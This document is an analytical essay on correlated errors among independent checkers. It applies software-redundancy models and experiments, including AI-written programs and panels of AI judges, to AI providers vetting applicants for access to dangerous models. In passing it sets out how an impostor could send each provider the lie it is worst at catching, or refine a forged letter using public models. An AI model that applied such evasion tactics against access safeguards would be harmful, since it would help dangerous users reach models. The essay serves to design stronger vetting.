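A central body is safer on this point only if it compares each new application with the earlier ones. If it let Keller apply four times and judged each application separately, his chance of admission would again be 18.5%, and one approval would give him access to every provider's model. The n in the first formula is strictly the number of attempts rather than the number of companies.

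### Reviewers who allow for each other

So far p has stayed the same as providers joined, but it could fall if each provider takes account of the others. One provider's approval changes whether Keller gets in anywhere only if the other three refuse him, and their refusals would be evidence against him. A reviewer who reasons this way should demand more proof than one who decides alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues along these lines, in reply to Bostrom and colleagues, that if people care only about the outcome, it isn't a stable strategy for each to act whenever their own impression is favourable.

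Separate checks could work surprisingly well if each provider were stricter. Suppose reviewers give each applicant a score, and the scores of honest and dangerous applicants follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce the error rates in the table. Four providers then raise the pass mark until each wrongly approves only 1.3% of dangerous applicants. Keller's chance of being admitted by at least one provider falls to 5%, the same as with the central body. Each provider now wrongly refuses about 24% of honest applicants, but only about 0.4% are refused by all four, compared with 10% by the central body. The honest scientist may have to apply more than once, and she may not get the model she wanted most.

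Peng and Garg reach a stronger version of this result. With many firms and random errors that are rarely extreme, independent evaluations select almost exclusively the best candidates, even if each firm's judgement is poor. But firms in their model have a fixed number of places to fill, so their standards have to rise as the number of offers each candidate could receive increases. An AI company can accept another customer without turning one away, so it has no similar pressure to raise its standards. Providers would probably have to agree on stricter standards, because competition gives each of them a reason to leave strict checks to the others.

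All the calculations above, except those for the central body, also assume that providers' errors are independent. Hiring data show that an assumption of independence can be nearly correct in one setting and badly wrong in another. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company closely matched the share expected if companies decided independently. However, the experimenters had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removed one reason for employers to agree.

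The same calculation gave too low a figure for the job seekers whom the single vendor screened. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation every time, compared with the roughly 3% expected if decisions were independent at the vendor's average refusal rate of 41.8%. The employers mostly used different algorithms, but applicants played the vendor's assessment games once and the results stayed on file for 330 days, so several algorithms judged the same person on the same data. Some of the applicants who were turned down every time may have applied only for jobs that didn't suit them. When Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its algorithms, each applicant passed at least 52. In a further simulation, applicants who tried a more realistic range of jobs had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere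 below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

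## Probability models of checkers who make the same mistakes

The employers in the hiring data rejected many of the same people partly because their algorithms scored the same stored test results. But checkers who share nothing can also make the same mistakes. For example, pupils who sit an exam in separate rooms tend to get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others.

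In the 1980s, separate teams were writing several programs for the same critical job, such as flying an aircraft or shutting down a reactor. Engineers developed mathematical models of how often all the programs would fail together. These models work just as well when the checkers are providers' reviewers and the failure is wrongly admitting someone.

### When some applicants are hard for everyone

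Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give each case a difficulty, θ (theta), which is the chance that a checker picked at random gets that case wrong. The checker is picked from all the reviewers and procedures that a company could plausibly have ended up with. A forged letter with the university's name misspelt might have a θ of 1%, and a stolen identity with a genuine publication record might have one of 41%.

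Suppose two companies design their vetting without ever speaking to each other, and the same dangerous applicant goes to both. For this one applicant, the model assumes that A's mistake makes B's no more likely, so the chance that both err is θ × θ, or θ². That is a generous assumption, since it rules out shared vendors and copied rules. But nobody knows which applicant will come next. The overall chance of a coincident error is therefore the average of θ² over all dangerous applicants, with each kind counted as often as it turns up:

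P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average. E[θ] is the ordinary error rate, so the first term is the figure that independent errors would give. Var(θ), the variance, measures how widely difficulty is spread around its average. It is zero if every applicant is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two companies that never communicate will still err together more often than independence predicts.

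The effect can be large. Let 90% of dangerous applicants have a θ of 1% and the other 10% a θ of 41%. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, the error rate used for the four providers earlier. Independent errors would coincide in 0.25% of cases. The model gives

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169

or 1.69%, nearly seven times as much, and almost all of it comes from the hard tenth.

In the same example, hard cases make up 10% of dangerous applicants but 82% of those A wrongly admits. B also makes more mistakes on hard cases, so although it wrongly admits 5% of dangerous applicants overall, it wrongly admits 34% of those who got past A. B is still useful as a second check because it stops two in three of the applicants A missed, but it would stop 19 in 20 if the two checkers' errors were independent.

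Eckhardt and Lee give a simpler example of how two unconnected checkers can make the same mistakes. Two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25% because they share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

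*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a closely related model that Hughes developed for machinery. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the second pump is more likely than usual to fail as well. In the extreme case, every environment causes either all the pumps to fail or none of them, and a second pump adds no protection. Under this model, two companies that each make errors in 5% of cases could both be wrong in anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of cases. Where they fall in that range depends only on how much difficulty varies between cases, which can't be inferred from the error rate.

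### What uneven difficulty does to four providers

If Keller is a typical dangerous applicant in the example above and applies to four providers, uneven difficulty lowers the chance that at least one admits him from 18.5% under independence to 12.3%, because the same number of mistakes falls on fewer people. It also raises the chance that all four admit him from 0.000625% to 0.28%, which is about 450 times as high.

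Uneven difficulty undermines the best argument for several checkers in the earlier calculations, the rule that approval by any two of the four opens all four models. That rule admitted 1.4% of dangerous applicants when errors were independent, compared with 5% for a central body, but it admits 5.5% when some applicants are harder to judge than others. If a hard-to-detect applicant fools one checker, he has a good chance of fooling a second and getting the two approvals he needs.

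The two-approval rule may still wrongly exclude fewer honest applicants than the central body. Suppose 80% of honest applicants have a 2% chance of wrongful refusal at each provider and the other 20%, perhaps scientists at small institutes that reviewers don't know, have a 42% chance. The average is 10%, as before. The two-approval rule then shuts out about 4% of honest applicants, and the central body shuts out 10%. The choice becomes a trade-off, because the rule admits a slightly larger number of dangerous people but excludes far fewer honest ones. If the four providers instead decide separately, all four refuse 0.62% of honest applicants. That share is still small, but it is about 60 times the figure for independent errors, and nearly all of those applicants belong to the 20% group.

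In Eckhardt and Lee's main model, several programs vote and the majority decides. Adding reviewers to such a panel makes a wrong decision more likely if more than half of all possible reviewers would get the case wrong. For example, if 60% of them would believe a stolen identity (θ = 60%), a panel of three wrongly approves the applicant 65% of the time and a panel of five 68%.

### Checkers with different weak spots

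Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same cases are hard for every company. But a case is only hard for a particular way of checking. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to deliberately different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), and gave each method its own difficulty for each case:

P(A and B both err) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two checkers do better than independent ones would.

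For example, suppose half of all dangerous applicants apply under their own names with forged letters, and the other half steal the identities of real virologists. Company A telephones the department through the university's switchboard. It admits only 1% of the forgers but 9% of the identity thieves, because the department truthfully confirms that the virologist works there. Company B compares a passport with a live image of the applicant's face. It admits 1% of the thieves but 9% of the forgers, whose passports are genuine. Each company has an overall error rate of 5%. Whichever group an applicant belongs to, the probability that both companies admit him is 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.09%. It would be 0.25% if the companies' errors were independent, and 0.41% if both companies relied on the telephone.

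Mixing methods can bring some benefit even without such convenient numbers. The square of θA − θB is never negative, so the average of θA² and θB² is never smaller than the average of θA × θB. If two telephone checks would be as good as two passport checks, then one of each is better than either pair, unless each case is equally hard for both methods. Littlewood extends this to larger groups. With five checkers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one, provided there is no reason to prefer one method to another.

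Doing better than independence is much harder. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, expect the covariance to be positive in most real cases and see no way to justify assuming otherwise for an actual system. Littlewood works through invented failure data for two types of machine component, A and B. A pair with one of each fails in an estimated 6.6% of cases, compared with 9.1% for two As and 7.6% for two Bs. If the components failed independently, the mixed pair would fail in only 2.9%. The realistic hope for vetting is probably similar, with different checks doing better than identical ones but worse than independent ones, since an applicant with a stolen name, a good false passport and a thorough knowledge of the virologist's career would be hard to catch both by telephone and on camera. Experimental evidence on how much deliberate differences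 help is also still scarce, according to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026).

A different method can also be too weak to be worth adding. Suppose company C wrongly admits 8% of identity thieves and 40% of forgers. Its strengths are the opposite of company A's, yet A and C together admit 0.56% of dangerous applicants, more than the 0.41% for two companies that both telephone. If companies knew that all dangerous applicants were forgers, two telephone checks would be best, admitting only 0.01%, so mixing methods is useful as protection when companies don't know which deception to expect.

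Having companies with different weak spots helps only if an applicant needs both approvals. When one is enough, the telephone company and the passport company together admit 9.9% of dangerous applicants, slightly more than the 9.6% that two telephone companies would admit, because companies with different weak spots let different people through.

### One fault that reaches every provider

In both models so far, each company makes its own mistake about the applicant, even when all of them are likely to make one. Other mistakes are made once and affect every company, as when a university's personnel office misses an invented doctorate. Engineers often describe such common-cause failures with a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of one component's failures whose cause also makes the others fail.

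The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the calculation in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), its handbook for analysing incidents at reactors. If Q is a component's total failure rate, then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where the first part covers failures that the component suffers alone and the second covers failures that strike the whole group. The model is all or nothing, so a common cause defeats every component or does not occur.

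Take four providers with the usual 5% error rate, and let a common cause account for 2.5 of those five percentage points, so that β is 0.5. In 2.5% of cases every provider wrongly admits the applicant. In the other 97.5%, each provider errs independently at a rate of about 2.56%, which brings its total back to 5%. The chance that at least one admits him is then

1 − 0.975 × (1 − 0.0256)⁴ = 12.1%

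and the chance that all four do is about 2.5%. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. For machinery, Littlewood cites estimates between 0.07 and 0.4.

The next table compares the models for a dangerous applicant who applies to all four providers. The average error rate is 5% in every row.

| How the errors arise | At least one approves | At least two approve | All four approve |
|---|---|---|---|
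| Independently | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.000625% |
| Uneven difficulty (θ of 1% or 41%) | 12.3% | 5.5% | 0.28% |
| Common cause behind half of each provider's errors | 12.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Always identically | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Uneven difficulty and a common cause give a dangerous applicant almost the same chance of admission by at least one provider, but admission by all four is about nine times as likely with a common cause. The number of dangerous people admitted somewhere is therefore not enough to identify which problem the providers have, but it would help to know how many approvals each person collected. Out of 1,000 dangerous applicants, uneven difficulty in this example gives about 69 people one approval, 36 two, 16 three and three all four. The common cause gives about 93 people one approval, four people two, almost nobody three, and 25 people all four. A gap at two and three approvals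 suggests that the providers are repeating one mistake made somewhere else, such as in a personnel office or at a vendor. It isn't proof, because a deception that fools nearly every reviewer would leave the same gap, and a common cause is mathematically just a case with a θ of 100%.

Nuclear engineers now mostly use models that count these in-between outcomes. The NRC's models use alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that affect exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Reactor operators use either alpha factors or a version of the beta model with extra terms. The NRC still considers the simple beta factor useful where data on common causes are limited or missing, as they are for the vetting of researchers.

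The model's main simplification is that β stays fixed when the checkers improve. Littlewood doubts this, because work that removes a component's own faults may leave the common ones untouched. Suppose each of the four providers trains its reviewers better and halves the errors that only it makes, while the personnel office does not change. The chance of admission by at least one provider drops from 12.1% to 7.4%, but the chance of admission by all four stays at 2.5%, and β rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Providers that assumed a constant β would have expected the common errors to fall too.

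Anyone using the beta factor must also decide which checkers belong to the same group, and company names are a poor guide. The NRC warns that parts from different manufacturers do not necessarily have different designs. Even pumps with different kinds of engine can share a weakness, as in 1998, when the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. If two otherwise different providers used the same vendor to check passports, they would have a shared reason to miss stolen identities but not forged letters, and a single β for all their errors would hide that difference.

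### When the applicant chooses the case

All these models assume that cases arrive in a fixed pattern, and their results hold only for that pattern. In the first example, one dangerous applicant in ten was a hard case. The inputs to programs and pumps are not chosen to defeat them, but people who want to deceive a provider will look for the hard cases and may learn from each other what works.

If every dangerous applicant copied the deception that fools each reviewer 41% of the time (θ = 41%), each provider's error rate would rise from 5% to 41%, even if reviewers were as careful as before. Two providers would both be wrong 16.8% of the time, ten times as often as before. At least one of four providers would admit a dangerous applicant 88% of the time, compared with 41% for a central body with the same weakness.

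In this situation, the providers' errors would be statistically independent because all the cases would be equally hard. The variance in difficulty would be zero, and 16.8% is 41% of 41%. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a high failure rate does not imply dependence and a low one does not imply independence. Finding no excess of coincident errors would therefore not be reassuring if every applicant was fooling nearly half the reviewers.

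Using different methods protects better against an impostor who can choose his deception. If two companies both telephone the department, he will steal an identity, and both will admit him 0.81% of the time. If one telephones and the other checks faces, either deception succeeds at both companies 0.09% of the time, so he gains nothing by switching. This is a better reason to mix methods than the hope of negative covariance, because it does not depend on how many forgers and thieves there are.

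But the advantage disappears if he needs only one approval and can send each company a different lie. He applies to the telephone company under a stolen name and to the passport company under his own, with a forged letter. Each company gets the kind of lie it is worst at catching, and the chance that at least one approves him is 17.2%, the same as if both used one method and he sent both the kind of lie that method is worst at catching. To prevent this, the companies would have to notice that the two applications came from one person, which is difficult when the names differ. If he needs both companies to approve the same named person, he has to tell both the same story.

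### What providers would have to measure

The numbers in these examples are invented, and some of the real ones would be harder to find than others. In software, θ is the hardest to estimate because it requires giving the same input to many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues consider this impractical for a new system because writing so many programs would be too expensive. A provider could estimate θ more easily by giving the same invented application to 20 of its reviewers and counting how many approve it. This would show how difficult the case is for reviewers who follow that provider's procedure, but not how difficult it is across all the procedures that different providers might adopt, because there are too few providers to sample.

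For two particular companies, counting coincident errors directly is more useful than using θ. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a dependency factor, which is the observed rate of coincident failure divided by the rate expected under independence. A value of one means independence. The example with hard and easy applicants gives about 6.8, and the telephone and passport companies give 0.36. A direct count also avoids a limitation of Eckhardt and Lee's result, which is an average over all the pairs of checkers that might have existed. The two actual companies could fail together more or less often than that average.

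The count would need many applications, because coincident errors are rare even when they happen several times as often as independence predicts. If the true rate is 1.69%, there is an 18% chance of seeing no coincident errors in 100 invented applications. In 1,000, the companies could expect about 17, compared with two or three if their errors were independent. Showing that the rate is low takes more applications. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. By the same arithmetic, 99% confidence that two companies jointly err in no more than 0.25% of cases would require about 1,840 invented applications without a coincident error.

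To estimate the beta factor, somebody would have to trace each coincident error to its source and check whether the companies had relied on the same vendor, letter or personnel office. Outsiders cannot do this from the published terms, but the companies could if they showed each other which record led to each error.

Nobody can measure the mix of deceptions that dangerous applicants will use next year, and a single dependency factor for a whole test would depend on how many forged letters and stolen identities its designers happened to include. It would be better to report the results for each kind of deception separately. Providers could then recalculate their risk when one kind became popular, and could also look at the worst kind by itself, since a determined applicant would choose it. Littlewood makes a similar separation for machinery, where engineers can keep what they know about each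 component and replace the pattern of conditions when it changes.

Testing could also make the companies' checks more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while reducing the differences between them. If two providers corrected their procedures against the same set of invented applications, each would probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes could be common to both. Withholding a different part of the set from each company would preserve some of the difference, but would leave each with errors that the other had learned to avoid.

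## Experiments with independently built programs and AI models

Software engineers have tested whether separate teams make the same mistakes. Their tests can be much larger than any test of vetting could be, because engineers can run every program on the same million cases and record which programs get each one wrong.

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs then run on the same input, and if their answers differ, the majority decides. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using a pair to control signals around Gothenburg.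 Some enthusiasts argued that the individual programs needn't be very good, since the vote would make up for their faults, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes.

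Students on advanced computing courses wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to get 200 random test cases right. The researchers tested each program on a different set of 200 so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

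Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 (including those six) were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

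But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Two inputs defeated eight programs at once. To find out whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

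where K is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, n is the total number of inputs, and P is the chance of such a coincidence on any one input if failures are independent. The result is the number of standard deviations between the count and the prediction. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the experiment gave 100.51.

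One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and an Irvine program, written at a university about 3,000 miles away, failed on all 323 of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

### How different mistakes can fail together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

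Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Some programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in quite different parts of the code, and this matters more for vetting. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, explained that these faults were connected by what the programs were computing for the inputs on which they failed, not by any particular wrong line. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures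 to their underlying faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably do little to prevent the faults that cause coincident failures.

Suppose company A never phones an applicant's department, while company B always phones but uses the number on the applicant's letter. Keller's forged letter would get past both companies, even though their mistakes are different. Comparing their manuals would not reveal a common flaw, but sending both companies the same forged letter would expose the problem.

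### The critics and the reply

The harshest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the technique's inventors, and several of his former students. They said the experiment had measured a "casual programming process", with classroom programmers, too little testing and too small a problem. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 they had removed before accepting the programs.

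Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that counting identical faults misses the point, because different faults can cause coincident failures. The published results of the six-program experiment did not include the failure data needed to test independence. On quality, their own programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they allowed that UCLA's inputs may have been unusually hard. They also pointed to a replication in which a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

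Another objection was that different wrong answers from two of three programs shouldn't count as a system failure. No wrong answer has a majority, so the system gives no answer instead of a false one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. Either way, vetting lacks this partial safeguard. The only wrong decision about a dangerous applicant is approval, so reviewers who are wrong for different reasons will still agree.

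The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. It cannot show that programs of a few hundred lines, written mostly by students with less than a year's work experience, behave like large professional systems. Knight and Leveson had warned in 1986 that the result might not extend to other programs. There is only weak evidence that experience doesn't prevent coinciding failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none.

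### Dependent errors and useful redundancy

Knight and Leveson said that a voting system may be less reliable than it would be if its programs failed independently. They did not say that writing several programs is a waste of money, and their finding leaves open how much more reliable a voting system is than a single program.

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several separately written programs running in parallel are significantly more reliable than even the best single program. Hatton also found the approach cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

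Knight and Leveson's data give this argument some support. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the data to compare the average single program with the average majority vote among three. A single program failed about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates would imply about one majority failure in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Shared errors therefore eliminated most of the expected benefit, but voting still removed about 95% of failures.

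The data support the claim that errors are not independent. People who cite the experiment as an argument against using several checks of any kind are usually relying on a different claim, that redundancy is useless, which the data do not support.

Hatton's argument also has a weakness. Part of the 19-fold gain came from outvoting a single bad program, and Littlewood and colleagues put the gain at 11-fold without that program. They also found that the gain from voting among the NASA programs ranged from about twofold to 64-fold across six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The gain was smallest where the individual programs were most reliable, so several versions may not always be better value. If vetting followed the same pattern, a second check would add least where the first was careful.

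Later researchers studied far more programs. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on more than 2.5 million, written for over 1,500 problems on a competition website that checks submissions automatically. Eckhardt and Lee's measure of difficulty requires many separate attempts at each case, which collections like these provide. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) accepted that separate teams make similar mistakes and that the improvement from diversity may not be dramatic. They still thought the case for diversity was strong, because the possible gain appeared larger than anyone could get by perfecting a single program.

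*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) draws the opposite practical conclusion from much the same premises. It accepts that the gain is real but considers it too small to justify the cost when engineers have other ways to tolerate faults. By then the two sides agreed about independence but disagreed about whether the remaining benefit was worth the cost.

### Programs written by AI

AI coding agents have made Knight and Leveson's original experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave its specification to five agent systems, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entrance test, and 27 of those programs never failed in a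 million further tests.

Even so, at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. More than half of the pairs of failing programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

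Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. Voting did very little against the shared mistakes. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419. This is what one would expect if a trio is almost perfect when only one member has the circle mistake, but repeats the mistake every time when two members have it.

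Choosing the right supplier would have worked better than voting, because all 11 OpenAI Codex programs that passed the entrance test then ran through the million tests without failing. But nobody could have known this beforehand, and an organisation choosing between vetting systems would have no such tests to go by.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment with weaker models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers collected programs for 224 problems from 12 models in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%.

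Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. If the same holds for vetting, a provider that asks one AI screener the same question in three ways will learn little from the extra answers, and perhaps least about unusual applicants.

### AI models as judges

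A reviewer's decision is more like a judgement about which of two accounts to believe than like a program. AI companies and researchers often use language models to make related judgements, such as which of two answers to a question is better, and some use panels of models in the hope that the models' mistakes will cancel out.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent models from different companies as judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers, each judge was right between 91% and 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At these error rates, one judge would repeat roughly 60% of another's mistakes. The invented mix of easy and hard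 applicants used earlier to illustrate Eckhardt and Lee's model gave a factor of 6.8, so real checkers can be at least as far from independent as in that example.

Statisticians can express such a correlation as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure describes how much separate information the panel holds and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. On a second set of 300 pairs, the average judge was right 71% of the time and the majority only 68%.

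Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models. The correlation between leading models and much weaker ones was just 0.07, but the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

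*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar dependence in an older generation of models that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

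Panels of people did better, with the equivalent of an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But the comparison favors people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, which meant a human panel could seldom be wrong as a group.

Giving more weight to the more reliable checkers can help when some are much better than others. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister tried this on early versions of the 20 NASA programs, whose failure rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%. Weighting each program by its record beat the other voting methods they tested, even when failures were strongly correlated. Kohli had less success because the nine models had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent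 judges. Providers would find it hard even to set such weights, since they seldom learn which reviewer was right about a dangerous applicant.

### Applicants whom every system gets wrong

Correlated errors also affect honest people, who lose most when every available system misjudges them. In the closest experiment to vetting, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*) had 20 models, mostly from 2024, rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 models in use, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20) if the decisions had been independent, and 75% if every employer had used the same model for the same job.

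So using different models was much better for applicants than using a single shared one, even though the models were far from independent. The 20% is not a rate of wrongful refusal, because some of the CVs were probably poor matches for the job. In the same study, Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. Better screeners might therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

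Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for the same pattern in commercial products. They examined 11 sets of images, speech clips and texts that three competing services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon had classified between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken digits, the services' error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the clips, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. People had little trouble with many of the cases that every service got wrong. For example, Toups and colleagues could easily label the expressions in images of faces that all three had misread.

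Improving one service rarely helped with items that all the services got wrong. On average, only about 10% of the items a service newly got right were ones both its competitors were getting wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's system for judging whether customer reviews were positive or negative corrected 303 errors on one dataset, all on reviews that at least one competitor already classified correctly. If AI providers improved their vetting in the same way, each might stop refusing people who already had access elsewhere, while all of them continued to refuse a virologist at a small institute.

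Using people instead of software would not necessarily solve this. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin disease and found that the dermatologists were even more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about the same image.

### From voting programs to separate approvals

If AI companies adopt common eligibility rules, every reviewer will work from the same text, just as the 27 students worked from one specification, and a gap in the rules would become a gap at every company. If the rules required a "verifiable affiliation" without saying whether an unpaid visiting title counts, two careful reviewers might both accept one that Keller had obtained with a single email. Ron and colleagues found that the interceptor specification left unclear how to measure an angle, which led some programs to fail in borderline cases. But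 clearer rules would not remove all the shared errors. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults they found came from the specification, and the AI agents' circle mistake was simply a geometry error.

The results for AI judges would matter most if providers used language models to read applications. Two companies that used different leading models could expect fewer shared errors than if they used the same one, but probably many more than if the models' errors were independent. This evidence is indirect, because the judges were comparing answers, not looking for forged letters. The experiments also did not test the danger that Keller could show his letter to publicly available models, ask what looked suspicious, and correct it before applying. The more alike the models' errors are, the better this would prepare him for a screener he had never seen.

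The programs in these experiments vote on one answer, whereas AI providers decide separately and a single approval gives access to a model. The table uses Knight and Leveson's published counts to show how much this difference matters for an average group of three of their programs.

| What it takes for the group to fail | Failures per million inputs | Failures per million if errors were independent |
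|---|---|---|
| One program used alone is wrong | About 700 | About 700 |
| At least two of the three are wrong | 37 | 1.1 |
| All three are wrong | 1.1 | Less than 0.001 |
| Any one of the three is wrong | About 2,070 | About 2,110 |

The same programs, with the same shared errors, are about 19 times safer than one program when they vote, but about three times more dangerous when one program's mistake is enough to cause a failure. Independence matters a great deal in the second and third rows and hardly at all in the last, which resembles Keller's position if any provider's model would serve his purpose. Experiments that show a benefit from several versions are therefore weak evidence for separate vetting as it works now, but they would support requiring providers to agree before anyone got access.

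Engineers often design their systems so that a disagreement triggers a safe state. In the Gothenburg railway system, the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes how each of several parallel channels in a nuclear plant can trigger a safe shutdown by itself. The equivalent for AI providers would be to let any provider's refusal stop an applicant everywhere. Providers that don't compare decisions don't even get the warning that a disagreement would give.

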